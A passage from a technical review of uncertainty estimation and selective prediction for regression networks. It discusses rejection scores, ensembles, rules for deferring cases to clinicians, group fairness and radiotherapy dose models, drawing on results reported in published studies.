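The network could also withhold its prediction when an input looks unfamiliar. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this form of selective prediction with several scores, setting each threshold to reject 5% of the validation images. The most successful score uses the 512 internal features that the network computes from each image. They fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the features of the training images, then rejected any new image whose features had a low density under it. A similar score measures the average distance to the ten nearest training images in feature space. The simpler scores were the variance output and, for the deep ensemble, the spread.

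The table compares the results for the first shifted set of cell images and for heart volumes. Coverage refers only to the images that the network did not defer.

| Network and rejection score | Cells: coverage (%) | Cells: answered (%) | Hearts: coverage (%) | Hearts: answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance network, no rejection | 54 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| Mean-variance network, feature density | 89 | 54 | 75 | 71 |
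| Mean-variance network, distance to neighbours | 86 | 57 | 74 | 91 |
| Mean-variance network, predicted variance | 69 | 69 | 75 | 69 |
| Deep ensemble, no rejection | 59 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Deep ensemble, feature density | 88 | 54 | 80 | 65 |
| Deep ensemble, spread | 66 | 75 | 76 | 69 |

Feature density combined with the mean-variance network restored coverage to 89–91% on all four shifted synthetic datasets. On heart volumes, it rejected 29% of the images and raised coverage by only two percentage points. It helped most on aerial images, where coverage rose from 70% to 77%, but it rejected 35% of them. Gustafsson and colleagues tried different numbers of Gaussians and neighbours but saw no consistent improvement.

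The variance output was a poor substitute for feature density. Rejecting by predicted variance raised coverage by 14 percentage points on the cell images in the table, but changed it by less than three points on the other three shifted synthetic datasets. Rejecting by the ensemble's spread worked somewhat better on chairs outside the training range, raising coverage from 62% to 75%.

Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why feature density worked so much better on synthetic images. They suggest that real images may need a better model of which inputs are common. The design of the datasets may also explain the difference. Half of the cell images in the shifted test set had counts from the training range, and the network's intervals were presumably still correct for them. Rejecting the other half was enough to restore coverage. But every heart in the test set was filled, so there was no familiar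 half to keep. Coverage was about 68% on the rejected heart images, not much below the 75% on the accepted ones.

If a few children appear among a hospital's adult patients, a score based on unusual features could identify them. But if a new scanner changes every video slightly, rejecting the most unusual videos may leave predictions for the rest just as badly calibrated.

Coverage is also an incomplete test of a rejection rule. When the deep ensemble rejected heart images by spread, coverage among the accepted images fell from 80% to 76%. Coverage was about 87% among the rejected images, probably because their intervals were wider. Removing them may still have lowered the average error, but Gustafsson and colleagues report only coverage and the share of images accepted, not the average error of the accepted images. Their results show that rejecting by variance did little for calibration,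 but not how well it removed large errors.

### Forest biomass from pretrained features

Many recent networks use features that a much larger model has already learned. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, used such features to estimate forest biomass, the mass of above-ground plant matter per hectare. NASA's GEDI mission provides laser-based values for scattered spots about 25 metres across, and the networks estimate the values in between. The networks' input comes from Tessera, a model that Young and Keshav helped to develop and that was pretrained on satellite images. They kept Tessera's features fixed and trained only the networks that used them.

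The ensemble comparison covers an area of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude in Guaviare, Colombia. Young and Keshav divided the area into tiles and removed any training tile next to a test tile, because neighbouring forest would have made the test too easy. They repeated this with ten random seeds. The test tiles come from the same region as the training tiles, so any distribution shift is much milder than in the heart or tissue datasets.

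The table compares a deep ensemble of five networks, a plain ensemble of five and Monte Carlo dropout with an attentive neural process, a network that also receives measured biomass values from nearby spots. It shows the standard deviation of the standardised errors, which should be 1, and the share of true values within one, two and three σ.

| Method | Standard deviation of z | Within 1σ (%) | Within 2σ (%) | Within 3σ (%) |
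|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Gaussian | 1 | 68.3 | 95.4 | 99.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.76 | 71.4 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| Plain ensemble | 10.26 | 41.8 | 69.8 | 82.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.54 | 24.1 | 52.8 | 73.1 |
| Attentive neural process | 1.00 | 79.1 | 94.1 | 98.0 |

The plain ensemble, which has no noise term, was again overconfident. The deep ensemble was much better but still overconfident, even though its members had variance outputs and the test area was close to the training area. Most of its overconfidence was in the tails. Its one-σ intervals were slightly too wide, but 3.5% of the true values fell outside three σ, about 13 times the share expected under a Gaussian. Multiplying every σ by 1.76 would correct the standard deviation of z but make the one-σ intervals far too wide.

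Young and Keshav attribute the neural process's better calibration to the nearby measurements it received, which show how much biomass varies locally. The ensemble did not receive them, so the two methods had different information. The neural process's advantage also looks smaller in terms of coverage, because 2% of the true values still fell outside its three-σ intervals. In the original units, the ensemble had a slightly smaller typical error, at 49.0 tonnes per hectare against 50.6, but took about ten times as long to train.

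A much older technique was as well calibrated as the neural process. Young and Keshav combined a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with kriging, a statistical method that interpolates the forest's errors between measured locations. The standard deviation of z was 0.98, and coverage was within half a point of the neural process's at all three levels. For the random forest alone, with σ taken from the disagreement between its trees, the standard deviation of z was 6.96, so good calibration here required an estimate of the remaining error.

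### Noisy photographs and silicon wafers

The biomass experiment tests the size of σ. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) also tested how well uncertainty ranks errors when the input gets worse. Their networks estimated the distance to each point in indoor photographs. At test time, the researchers added random noise to every photograph, at strengths ranging from almost none to a fixed maximum. Before comparing the methods, they scaled each method's uncertainty values by one factor fitted on held-out data.

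They compared three established methods with their own. Their method splits each prediction into a size and a direction, and trains the direction to have a length of 1. The uncertainty value depends on how far the length of the predicted direction is from 1. In the table, a higher rank correlation with the actual error is better, and lower values are better in the other two columns.

| Method | Rank correlation | Calibration error | Typical error of the estimates |
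|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential regression | 0.14 | 0.061 | 0.124 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.26 | 0.065 | 0.119 |
| Ensemble | 0.47 | 0.184 | 0.123 |
| Size and direction | 0.54 | 0.216 | 0.149 |

The ensemble ranked errors much better than the other two established methods, but its calibration error was about three times as large. Choi and colleagues' own method ranked errors even better than the ensemble, but its calibration was worse and its typical error was 20% larger. Tolloso and colleagues' molecular networks showed a similar conflict between ranking and calibration.

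The varying noise probably helped all the methods rank errors, because strong noise in a photograph is easy to detect and tends to produce larger errors. Differences between inputs may be subtler in practice. On measurements from a semiconductor factory, to which Choi and colleagues added no noise, the ensemble's rank correlation was only 0.12. Dropout's was −0.06 and evidential regression's was −0.18, so these two methods tended to be slightly more confident where their errors were larger.

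Choi and colleagues' method reached 0.76 on the factory data. The result is impressive but needs confirmation elsewhere, because the data are private, several of the researchers work for Samsung, and the company funded the study.

### Where ensembles still lead

On the six real datasets of Gustafsson and colleagues, the plain ensemble's coverage fell short of 90% by 10.2 percentage points on average. The deep ensemble fell short by 11.4, the quantile network by 13.6, the fixed-width intervals by 14.2 and the single mean-variance network by 14.4. Using five mean-variance networks instead of one therefore reduced the shortfall by about three points. The tissue images strongly affect this comparison. Without them, the deep ensemble's average shortfall is 6.7 points, compared with 10.5 for the plain ensemble and 11.1 for the single mean-variance network.

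The plain ensemble does surprisingly well here, given its poor results on biomass and in the earlier tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the held-out correction, which added the same width to every interval and so made up, on average, for the missing noise term.

The heart volumes are the most relevant comparison for the ejection-fraction network. On filled hearts, the deep ensemble's 90% intervals were narrower than the single mean-variance network's and covered more of the volumes, 80% against 73%, but they still missed twice as many as they should have. On the contracted hearts used for validation, the ensemble's intervals were 40 millilitres wide on average, against 52 for the single network, and its average error was 10.1 millilitres, against 12.7.

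This advantage is less certain to carry over to networks that start from pretrained weights and then continue training on the hospital's data. Members that start from the same pretrained weights may differ less than networks with separate random starts. *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, by Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, tested six tasks with realistic shifts. Ensembles generally improved both accuracy and calibration, but not when the researchers fine-tuned large language models. Five of the six tasks started from pretrained networks, and all five were classification. The only regression task, estimating wealth in Africa from satellite images, used networks trained from scratch. A hospital that fine-tunes a pretrained video network should therefore check whether five copies disagree more on unfamiliar patients before it pays for all of them.

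## Rules for passing a case to a clinician

The previous section's most successful rejection rule withheld predictions for images with unusual features. A hospital may also want to defer ordinary-looking patients whose estimates are likely to be wrong. The simplest rule compares σ with a threshold τ. The network answers if σ is at most τ, and otherwise a clinician takes the case. Researchers call this selective regression when the network predicts a number. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, describe such a rule by two quantities:

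share answered = share of patients with σ ≤ τ

error among answered cases = average of (y − μ)² over those patients

(Papers on the subject call the share answered "coverage", but it has nothing to do with the coverage of prediction intervals.)

The sparsification curve described earlier plots the error against the share of cases answered, for every possible threshold. Suppose the example network's σ is correct for each of 100 patients, and equals 3 points for 40 of them, 5 for 30, 8 for 20 and 12 for the remaining 10. In the last column of the table, each deferral counts as a squared error of 36.

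| Threshold for σ | Share answered | Mean squared error among answered cases | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| 8 | 90% | 26.6 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 70% | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 40% | 9.0 | 25.2 |

A fixed penalty for each deferral determines the best threshold, which the curve alone does not. If the estimate is the conditional mean, its expected squared error is σ², so the network should answer when σ² is below the penalty. Cheng, Cao and colleagues prove in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) that no other rule has a lower expected loss. With a penalty of 36, the network should answer when σ is below 6, which corresponds to the 70% row. A hospital could instead start from a limit on the error among answered cases. Kompa and colleagues note that a rule for either objective can be converted into a rule for the other.

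### Comparing the network with the clinician

A fixed cost ignores the fact that clinicians also find some patients harder than others. A better rule compares the two expected losses for each patient:

defer if the network's expected loss > the clinician's expected loss + the cost of asking

*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) describes a version of the rule without a penalty for consulting the clinician. It suggests estimating the clinician's error from her accuracy on similar earlier patients, or from a second network that predicts when experts will disagree.

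With squared error, each side splits into noise variance and the distance from the best estimate that the video allows:

network: noise variance + network's own error

clinician: noise variance + clinician's own error + cost of asking

If the clinician sees only the same video as the network, the noise variance is the same for both and cancels when their errors are compared. The network should then defer only if its own error exceeds the clinician's own error plus the penalty for asking.

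Suppose the clinician's own error is 9 and asking her adds a penalty of 2, both in squared points. The table applies the rule to two new patients, U and V, and to patient B, whose video is blurred. In the last column, the clinician orders a new scan, which adds an extra penalty of 5. The scan lowers the noise variance to 9 for U and B but doesn't change it for V.

| Patient | Noise variance | Network's own error | Network's total | Clinician's total, same video | Clinician's total, new scan |
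|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 25 | 4 | 29 | 36 | 25 |
| V | 4 | 36 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 64 | 4 | 68 | 75 | 25 |

If no new scan is available, the network should answer for U (29 against 36) and B, and defer V (40 against 15). B's total variance is much larger than V's, so no threshold on total variance can defer V without also deferring B.

A new scan changes the decision for U and B because the clinician no longer has to work with the same noise. Deferring B now saves 43 squared points. For V, a new scan adds cost without any benefit, so the clinician should read the existing video. Total variance is therefore a more reasonable guide where clinicians can order tests. Kompa and colleagues also suggest requesting further laboratory values when a prediction is highly uncertain.

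The network's own error is harder to estimate, because neither ensemble spread nor evidential regression measures it reliably. It is safer to have clinicians read some held-out videos and to compare the clinicians' squared errors with the network's. The noise then cancels on average, though not for each patient. The comparison needs a better reference than one clinician's tracing, because a clinician judged against her own tracing would appear to make no errors.

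The rule also assumes that the clinician's reading replaces the network's estimate. Kompa and colleagues point out that the hospital could still show her the estimate. If the two readings of U's video had independent errors, their best weighted average would have an error of 1/(1/4 + 1/9), or 2.8. Adding the cost of asking would bring the total to 29.8, almost as good as the 29 for the network alone.

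### Patients near a treatment cutoff

Squared error penalizes a 5-point mistake equally everywhere on the scale, but the mistake matters more for treatment when the patient is near a treatment cutoff. Suppose the hospital treats patients whose ejection fraction is below 40%. Patient W has an estimate of 60% and a σ of 8, and patient X has an estimate of 42% and a σ of 4. The chance that the true value is below the cutoff is 0.6% for W and 31% for X. A rule based on the width of the interval would defer W before X, even though W's treatment is hardly in doubt.

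The expected-loss rule can use the harm from a wrong decision instead of squared error. Let p be the chance that the true value is below 40%. If failing to treat such a patient does 10 units of harm and treating someone unnecessarily does 5, the expected harm is 10p without treatment and 5(1 − p) with it. The better option has an expected harm of 0.06 units for W and 3.1 for X. If the expected harm from the clinician's decision and the burden of asking her add up to 1 unit, only X should go to her.

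The width of the distribution still affects p, as the example of patients A and B in the first section showed, and its shape can too. Patient K, with peaks at 40% and 60%, has a 25% chance of being below 40%, but a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give 16%.

This rule also depends on the scale of σ. If the network output half the correct σ for X, her calculated chance would fall from 31% to 16%. Recalibrating σ may therefore improve the rule.

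### Setting a threshold with a bound on failures

Many hospitals could state a failure rate they would accept, though few can quantify the harm from an error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that lets the user of a trained classifier set an error limit and rejects enough cases to stay within it with high probability. *Risk-Controlled Selective Prediction for Regression Deep Neural Network Models* (Jiang, Zhao and Wang, 2020) addresses the regression version, which Shah and colleagues describe as minimising the share of rejected cases while keeping the error within a limit.

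A simple version for ejection fraction counts any error above 10 points as a failure. Suppose the hospital wants failures in at most 5% of answered cases and tests four thresholds on 300 labelled patients. The upper bound in the table is the true failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing as few failures as the test found, or fewer.

| Threshold for σ | Patients answered | Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
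|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 160 | 2 | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 210 | 6 | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 270 | 16 | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The hospital starts with the strictest threshold and moves down the table until a bound exceeds 5%, so it chooses a threshold of 5. A threshold of 6 had an observed failure rate of 2.9%, but 210 patients are too few to rule out a true rate above 5%.

Testing several thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the hospital fixes their order in advance. It can only choose an unsafe threshold if the first unsafe one in the list passes, and the probability of that is at most 5%. The hospital needs at least 59 answered cases to support a 5% limit on the failure rate at this level of confidence, even if there are no failures. It needs 93 if there is one failure and 124 if there are two.

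Bounding the average squared error is much harder and less practical than counting failures, because one rare error can be enormous. Ejection fraction lies between 0% and 100%, so a squared error can be as large as 10,000. With 200 answered cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that uses only this range, gives an upper limit 865 above the observed average. Even if the network made no errors in the test, this limit would correspond to a typical error of 29 percentage points.

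The patients used to set the threshold should have no other role. Almost any threshold would look safe on patients used to train the network. Patients used to choose between networks or confidence scores are also unsuitable, because the chosen one may have done well on them by chance. Suppose ten scores each have a true failure rate of 8% and their results are independent. If the hospital picks the score with the fewest failures in 100 cases, there is a 61% chance that this score will show four or fewer, which is at most half its true rate.

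If a hospital with few labelled patients selects cases by comparing σ with a threshold, it can skip variance scaling and keep some of those patients for other uses. Multiplying every σ by 1.5 and raising the threshold from 5 to 7.5 would select the same patients. Scaling σ can change the order of the patients if the rule instead uses the chance of being below a cutoff.

A conformal interval fitted to all patients may have the wrong coverage for those not passed to a clinician. In the earlier example, where half the patients were like A and half like B, the fixed-width interval reached 10.3 points either side of the estimate. If all patients like B are passed to a clinician, fitting the interval only to the remaining patients reduces this to about 4.9 points. Later risk-control methods likewise combine a selection step with conformal calibration.

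A target accuracy gives less assurance than a bound on the error rate. *DEGRE*, by Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, chooses a threshold for medical image classifiers by minimising a weighted sum of the shortfall from a target accuracy, the distance from a target rejection rate and the calibration error. The targets were 99% accuracy on accepted images and 5% rejection. On scans for bleeding in the head, an ensemble of five networks reached only 92.9% accuracy and rejected 6.7% of images. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 images, with two errors among the 28 accepted. If so, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 21%.

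### Learning when to defer

Developers can also train the decision to defer instead of applying a threshold to σ. Cheng and colleagues give the network another output, which determines whether it answers. In one version of their loss, this output becomes a number a between 0 and 1, and the loss for one patient is

a(y − μ)² + (1 − a)c

where c is the cost of deferral. Its derivative with respect to a is (y − μ)² − c, so training raises a when the squared error is below the cost and lowers it otherwise. For patients with the same input, a moves towards 1 if their average squared error is below c. The network thus learns on which side of the cost a patient falls without ever estimating her variance.

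Deferred patients also have less influence on the estimate, because the loss multiplies their errors by a small a. Early in training, nearly every error may exceed the cost, so the network can learn to defer everyone before it learns to estimate anything. The estimates then stop improving, much as patient H dropped out of training. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by first training only the estimate, for 40 of 100 passes through the data on one task.

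One of their tests used 2,579 images of breast tissue, each with a pathologist's score from 0 to 1 for the density of tumour cells. An ordinary network had a mean squared error of 0.0168. The table shows the results for three deferral costs, with all errors and costs multiplied by 1,000.

| Cost of deferral | Share deferred | Squared error, answered | Squared error, deferred | Average cost | Answering all or deferring all, whichever is cheaper |
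|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 2.7 | 31.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 53% | 6.8 | 40.4 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| 25 | 24% | 12.9 | 46.6 | 16.0 | 16.8 |

The deferred images were clearly the harder ones. Cheng and colleagues compare the average cost only with that of the ordinary network, which overstates the method's benefit when the deferral cost is low. The last column gives a fairer comparison, in which learned deferral reduced the average cost by 26% at a deferral cost of 15 but by only about 5% at a deferral cost of 25, which is within the variation between runs. On a task of estimating age from photographs, with a deferral cost of 60, the method's average cost was 59.8, hardly better than deferring everyone.

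Cheng and colleagues also compared their method with two that target a fixed rejection rate. One applies a threshold to a separately learned variance. The other, *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019), trains the prediction and the rejection together. At roughly equal rejection rates on four tabular datasets, Cheng and colleagues' method had the smaller error among accepted cases in 16 of 17 comparisons with the variance threshold and 15 of 17 with SelectiveNet, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. This isn't a strong reason for a hospital that already has a reasonable σ to retrain its network.

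None of these methods uses information about the clinician's errors. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) replaces the fixed cost c with the expert's actual loss plus a base cost for asking. Suppose a training patient has a recorded value of 50%, the network estimates 44% and the clinician estimates 47%. With squared error and a base cost of 2, the loss is 36 for answering and 9 + 2 = 11 for deferring, so training moves the network towards deferring on similar patients. Averaged over many patients, this amounts to learning the expected-loss rule, because noise in the recorded values affects both losses equally.

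When several experts are available, the network learns when to answer and when to pass the case to one of them. Mao and colleagues train the estimate and this choice together, or add the choice to a network that is already trained. They prove that nearly minimising their surrogate loss also brings the true loss close to its minimum, if the losses are bounded and the models are flexible enough.

Mao and colleagues tested the method on three small tabular datasets. The predictor was a linear model, and the three "experts" were neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers. On data on concrete strength, the linear model alone had a mean squared error of 120. Letting the system defer to experts reduced this to 115 with one expert, 44 with two and 37 with three, not counting any penalty for asking. They don't report the experts' own errors or how often the system asked them. The improvement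 could therefore come mostly from asking better networks more often, rather than from choosing the right cases.

No human took part in these experiments. Applying the method to three clinicians with 5,000 training videos would require 15,000 readings. Adding the choice to an existing network could reduce this number, since only the patients used to learn the choice would need readings. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) keeps the same framework and gives the computation needed to query an expert as one example of a base cost, but a clinician's time is harder to express in squared points.

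Liu and colleagues applied learned deferral to medical diagnoses without using readings from clinicians. They trained an ensemble of 50 networks, then gave its outputs and two measures of uncertainty to another network that either made the diagnosis or deferred. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, this second network deferred 36% of patients. A learned rule without the uncertainty information deferred 69% at the same F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed and false diagnoses.

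A plain threshold on the ensemble's uncertainty was sometimes almost as good as the learned rule. To reach an F1 score of 0.90 for heart attacks recorded in hospital notes, the threshold deferred 51% of patients and the learned rule deferred 49%. But the threshold failed when the task was to predict whether patients had other diseases, because many of the ensemble's wrong predictions had low uncertainty. On that task, the learned rule still raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.82 by deferring 49% of patients.

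Liu and colleagues calculate their overall score as if every deferred patient receives the correct diagnosis, so the score can't be used to tell whether the clinicians would have done better. The weight that controls deferral is also hard to interpret as a penalty for deferring. In the heart-attack test, lowering it from 1.31 to 1.23 raised the deferral rate from 38% to 56%.

Nguyen Hong and colleagues set aside 20% of the images, separate from the training and test images, to learn which of an ensemble's predictions are likely to be wrong. Their inputs are the highest average probability and the entropy of the average probabilities, which they call disagreement. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, however, the highest probability determines the entropy, so a rule using both can rank images better than the highest probability alone only if a higher probability did not consistently mean fewer errors.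 That makes it hard to explain one of their largest gains, on the head scans, where the area under the curve of error against share answered fell from 0.033 to 0.009.

The methods differ mainly in what they require or assume about the clinician:

| Method | Data from clinicians | Assumption about deferred cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold with a bound on failures | None beyond the recorded values | None, because the bound covers only answered cases |
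| Cheng and colleagues | None beyond the recorded values | A cost known in advance, the same for every patient in the experiments |
| Liu and colleagues | None beyond the recorded diagnoses | The same cost for every patient; clinicians are always right in the overall score |
| Mao and colleagues | Each expert's estimate for every case used to learn the choice | Experts continue to make the same kinds of errors |

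### Groups whose error rises as the network answers less

A stricter threshold should lower the average error among answered cases, but the error can still rise for one group. Shah and colleagues found this in data on the annual medical expenses of 1,000 people, about a third of whom were men. As the model answered fewer cases, its error fell for women and rose for men.

They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 90% of cases belong to a majority group. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both groups have the same average outcome for any given inputs. Only the noise variance differs:

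majority: 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂

minority: 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂)

A model that doesn't receive the group learns the weighted average of the two groups' noise variances, which is 0.1x₁ + 0.12x₂ + 0.015. It is therefore most confident when both inputs are near zero. The noise variance there is close to zero for the majority but 0.15 for the minority, ten times the model's prediction. If the model answers every case, the mean squared error is 0.125 for both groups. As the threshold becomes stricter, the error falls towards zero for the majority and rises to about 0.15 for the minority.

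In Shah and colleagues' example, the model ranks the minority's cases wrongly, so a stricter threshold makes its answers worse for them. The effect is different when σ is only too small for one group. In the earlier example, children's errors were typically twice the stated σ. A stricter threshold would still lower their error, though it would remain higher than adults' error at the same σ.

Shah and colleagues propose that a stricter threshold should never raise any group's error. They prove that this holds if patients with the same internal features have the same average outcome and the same variance in every group. The predicted variance is then correct within each group, so removing the cases with the largest variance lowers the average error of the rest.

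To encourage such features, they train a separate predictor for each group and add a penalty when a group's own predictor does better than one chosen at random. The hospital would need to know each patient's group only during training. On the medical expenses, one version of the penalty reduced men's error, averaged over all thresholds, from 0.0175 to 0.0120, and women's from 0.0129 to 0.0087. On data about crime in American communities, the other version reduced the minority group's error from 0.0345 to 0.0296 but slightly raised the majority's, from 0.0040 to 0.0045. Both groups' errors in the crime data had tended to fall with stricter thresholds even without the penalty, so the problem doesn't always arise.

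These tests were small. The expenses test set had about 200 people, so only about 14 men would remain if the model answered a fifth of the cases in each group. A hospital can check for the same fault by plotting the curve separately for each group it has recorded. Proving that a threshold is safe for a group takes more data. To support the 5% limit for children, the network would have to answer at least 59 children's cases without a failure.

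## What clinical studies have found

An uncertainty threshold chosen on one group of patients may miss more failures in another. Schneider, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty estimation for reliable neural network-based radiotherapy dose modelling*, tested this with networks that calculate radiation doses.

Radiotherapy delivers its dose in many segments, each a beam of one shape from one direction. Monte Carlo simulation, which follows individual particles through the body, calculates the dose from a segment accurately but can take minutes. A neural network takes seconds or less. The machine in this study combines a treatment beam with an MRI scanner, and speed matters because clinicians can adapt the plan to that day's anatomy while the patient waits on the table.

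### A threshold fixed in advance

The dataset contains 6,713 segments from 130 patients. Schneider and colleagues trained their networks on 75 patients, kept ten for recalibration and tested on the other 45. Simulations with 50 million particles per segment supplied the correct doses. They compared three confidence values:

- a variance head, added to a trained network whose other parameters stayed fixed
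- the spread of six networks without variance outputs, three trained with one loss and three with another
- the spread of ten passes through one network with Monte Carlo dropout

All three estimated the doses about equally accurately. Schneider and colleagues then corrected each σ with an isotonic regression fitted on the ten recalibration patients. The table shows the ENCE (the average relative gap between stated and actual error at similar σ) and the rank correlation between a segment's average σ and its average error.

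| Measure | Variance head | Ensemble of six | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCE before correction | 42% | 237% | 657% |
| ENCE after correction | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| Rank correlation | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Computation, relative to one network | About 1 | About 6 | About 10 |

An ENCE of 237% means that typical errors were, on average, more than three times the stated σ. The ensemble and the dropout network have no noise term, but simulated doses contain little noise, so most of the missing variance probably came from errors that all the ensemble members or dropout passes shared.

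For the threshold test, a segment failed if fewer than 95% of its points matched the simulation, with a tolerance of 3% in dose and 3 millimetres in position. Schneider and colleagues split the 45 test patients in half and added the ten recalibration patients to one half. They used that half to choose, for each method, the threshold at which 10% of accepted segments failed. They then applied each threshold unchanged to the 1,247 segments in the other half. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the other rows.

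| Result on the second half | Variance head | Ensemble of six | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments accepted | 60% | 77% | 45% |
| Failures among accepted segments | 7.5% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Share of all failures flagged | 66% | 49% | 77% |
| Failures among flagged segments | 22% | 30% | 19% |
| Failures accepted, per 1,000 segments | 45 | 70 | 32 |
| Good segments flagged, per 1,000 segments | 312 | 161 | 446 |

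(The abstract gives 44% as the lowest acceptance rate and 9.5% as the highest failure rate, where the text has 45% and 9.1%.)

All three methods met the target, but the target was not very demanding. The figures imply that about 14% of segments would have failed without flagging. The ensemble lowered the failure rate to 9.1% among accepted segments but missed half of the failures.

Schneider and colleagues suggest running the simulation on flagged segments. Since the simulation defines the correct dose here, failures across all segments would fall to 7.0% with the ensemble, 4.5% with the variance head and 3.2% with dropout. But the dropout network would need simulations for more than half of the segments, which would lose much of the time the network was meant to save.

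The methods are hard to compare because their thresholds gave very different trade-offs between catching failures and flagging good segments. A rough comparison is to subtract the share of good segments flagged from the share of failures flagged, which gives 31 percentage points for the ensemble, 30 for the variance head and 25 for dropout. By this measure, the ensemble was hardly better than the variance head, and it took about six times the computation.

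The test also gives less assurance than one would expect from 1,247 segments. The ensemble accepted about 960 segments, and about 87 of those failed. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, calculated as in the previous section, is 10.7%, slightly above the target. The other two methods have bounds of about 9%. All three bounds assume that the segments are independent, but the segments come from only about half of the 45 test patients.

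A plan has about 52 segments on average, so if a single flagged segment triggered a new simulation of the whole plan, nearly every plan would need one. Schneider and colleagues propose using the share of flagged segments, or one uncertainty value for the plan, as the trigger instead.

### What the rankings reflect

The rank correlation of 0.76 is not directly comparable with the correlation of 0.29 for the real ejection-fraction network, because each segment's σ and error are averages over many points. Averaging cancels much of the random variation in individual errors, which makes a higher correlation possible.

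*Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction* (Tan, Wang and McBeth, 2024) measured correlations both ways. Its networks use a CT scan and outlines of the tumour and nearby organs to predict the dose that a new treatment plan should deliver. The data come from a public challenge with 340 head-and-neck cancer patients, 100 of them for testing.

| Confidence value | Rank correlation, point by point | Rank correlation, patient averages |
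|---|---|---|
| Evidential regression, model uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Evidential regression, noise variance | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Spread of five networks | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Averaging raised every correlation. It also changed which method came first, although 100 patients are too few to separate 0.83 from 0.86.

The choice of error measure can change the order too. In Schneider and colleagues' study, the variance head's σ had the strongest correlation with average error. With a stricter clinical test, which allows only 1% and 1 millimetre, the ensemble did best. Its correlation with the share of matching points was −0.52, compared with −0.38 for dropout and −0.35 for the variance head. (Negative values are the right ones here, because a larger σ should go with fewer matching points.)

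A correlation between predicted uncertainty (σ) and error may come partly from differences between tumour sites, which the hospital already knows. Errors were smallest for prostate patients, at about 0.11 in Schneider and colleagues' units, and largest for head-and-neck patients, at 0.19, and uncertainty followed much the same pattern. A hospital could choose to simulate every head-and-neck segment without using σ, so it matters whether σ also ranks segments by error within one tumour site.

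*Uncertainty-Aware Body Composition Analysis with Deep Regression Ensembles on UK Biobank MRI* (Langner, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2021) compared ensembles with single networks on scans from UK Biobank, a British research collection that includes body scans of tens of thousands of volunteers. The ensembles, each made up of ten mean-variance networks, estimated six quantities, including abdominal fat, thigh muscle and liver fat content. In cross-validation on 8,539 people, the ensemble's mean absolute error was 12% lower than that of a single network trained on squared error. The average relative error was below 5% for five of the quantities but 26% for liver fat.

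Errors and σ both tended to be larger for larger bodies. On normal scans, removing the people with the largest estimates lowered the average error almost as much as removing those with the largest σ. A hospital could run the same check for ejection fraction by ranking patients by the estimate alone or by a simple image-quality score.

The σ values were more informative on 330 scans with faults such as metal objects or unusual positioning. Many estimates from these scans were accurate despite the fault, and σ tended to be high only where the estimate was badly wrong. Among another 1,107 people, σ was also high for a person with a wasted right leg, for whom several estimates were wrong.

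Langner and colleagues then applied the ensemble to 29,234 people who had no reference values. They had already visually inspected the scans and excluded those with faults, so the ensemble was not run on the cases in which σ was most useful.

### Confidence values on the wrong scale

In the study by Tan and colleagues, the average error was roughly twice the typical σ for all three methods. If errors followed a normal distribution with the stated σ, this ratio could not exceed 0.8, so the stated σ values were too small by a factor of at least two. Tan and colleagues, however, cite the ratio as a reason to consider the size of their uncertainty values reasonable.

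Tan and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues, in an earlier study using data from the same challenge, multiplied the uncertainty by a separate factor for each organ or target region. Tan and colleagues see no clear justification for doing this in evidential regression, where the network's outputs define the variance. Given the ratio above, though, a factor fitted on the 40 validation patients would probably have helped.

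The evidential results of Tan and colleagues also fit the criticism by Meinert and colleagues that the data don't determine how the variance divides between model uncertainty and noise. Average model uncertainty was 2.80 and average noise variance was 0.20, both in squared grays (the gray is the unit of radiation dose). The ratio of noise variance to model uncertainty gives a ν of about 0.07, close to the zero towards which the original loss pushes it. Tan and colleagues changed that loss because training with it was unstable, so the mathematical argument may not apply exactly to their model.

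To defend the division, they added strong random noise to the scans. The distribution of the noise variance changed about ten times as much as that of model uncertainty. But the spread of the five networks, which has no noise term, changed about as much as the noise variance did. Sensitivity to added noise is therefore weak evidence that a value measures only noise.

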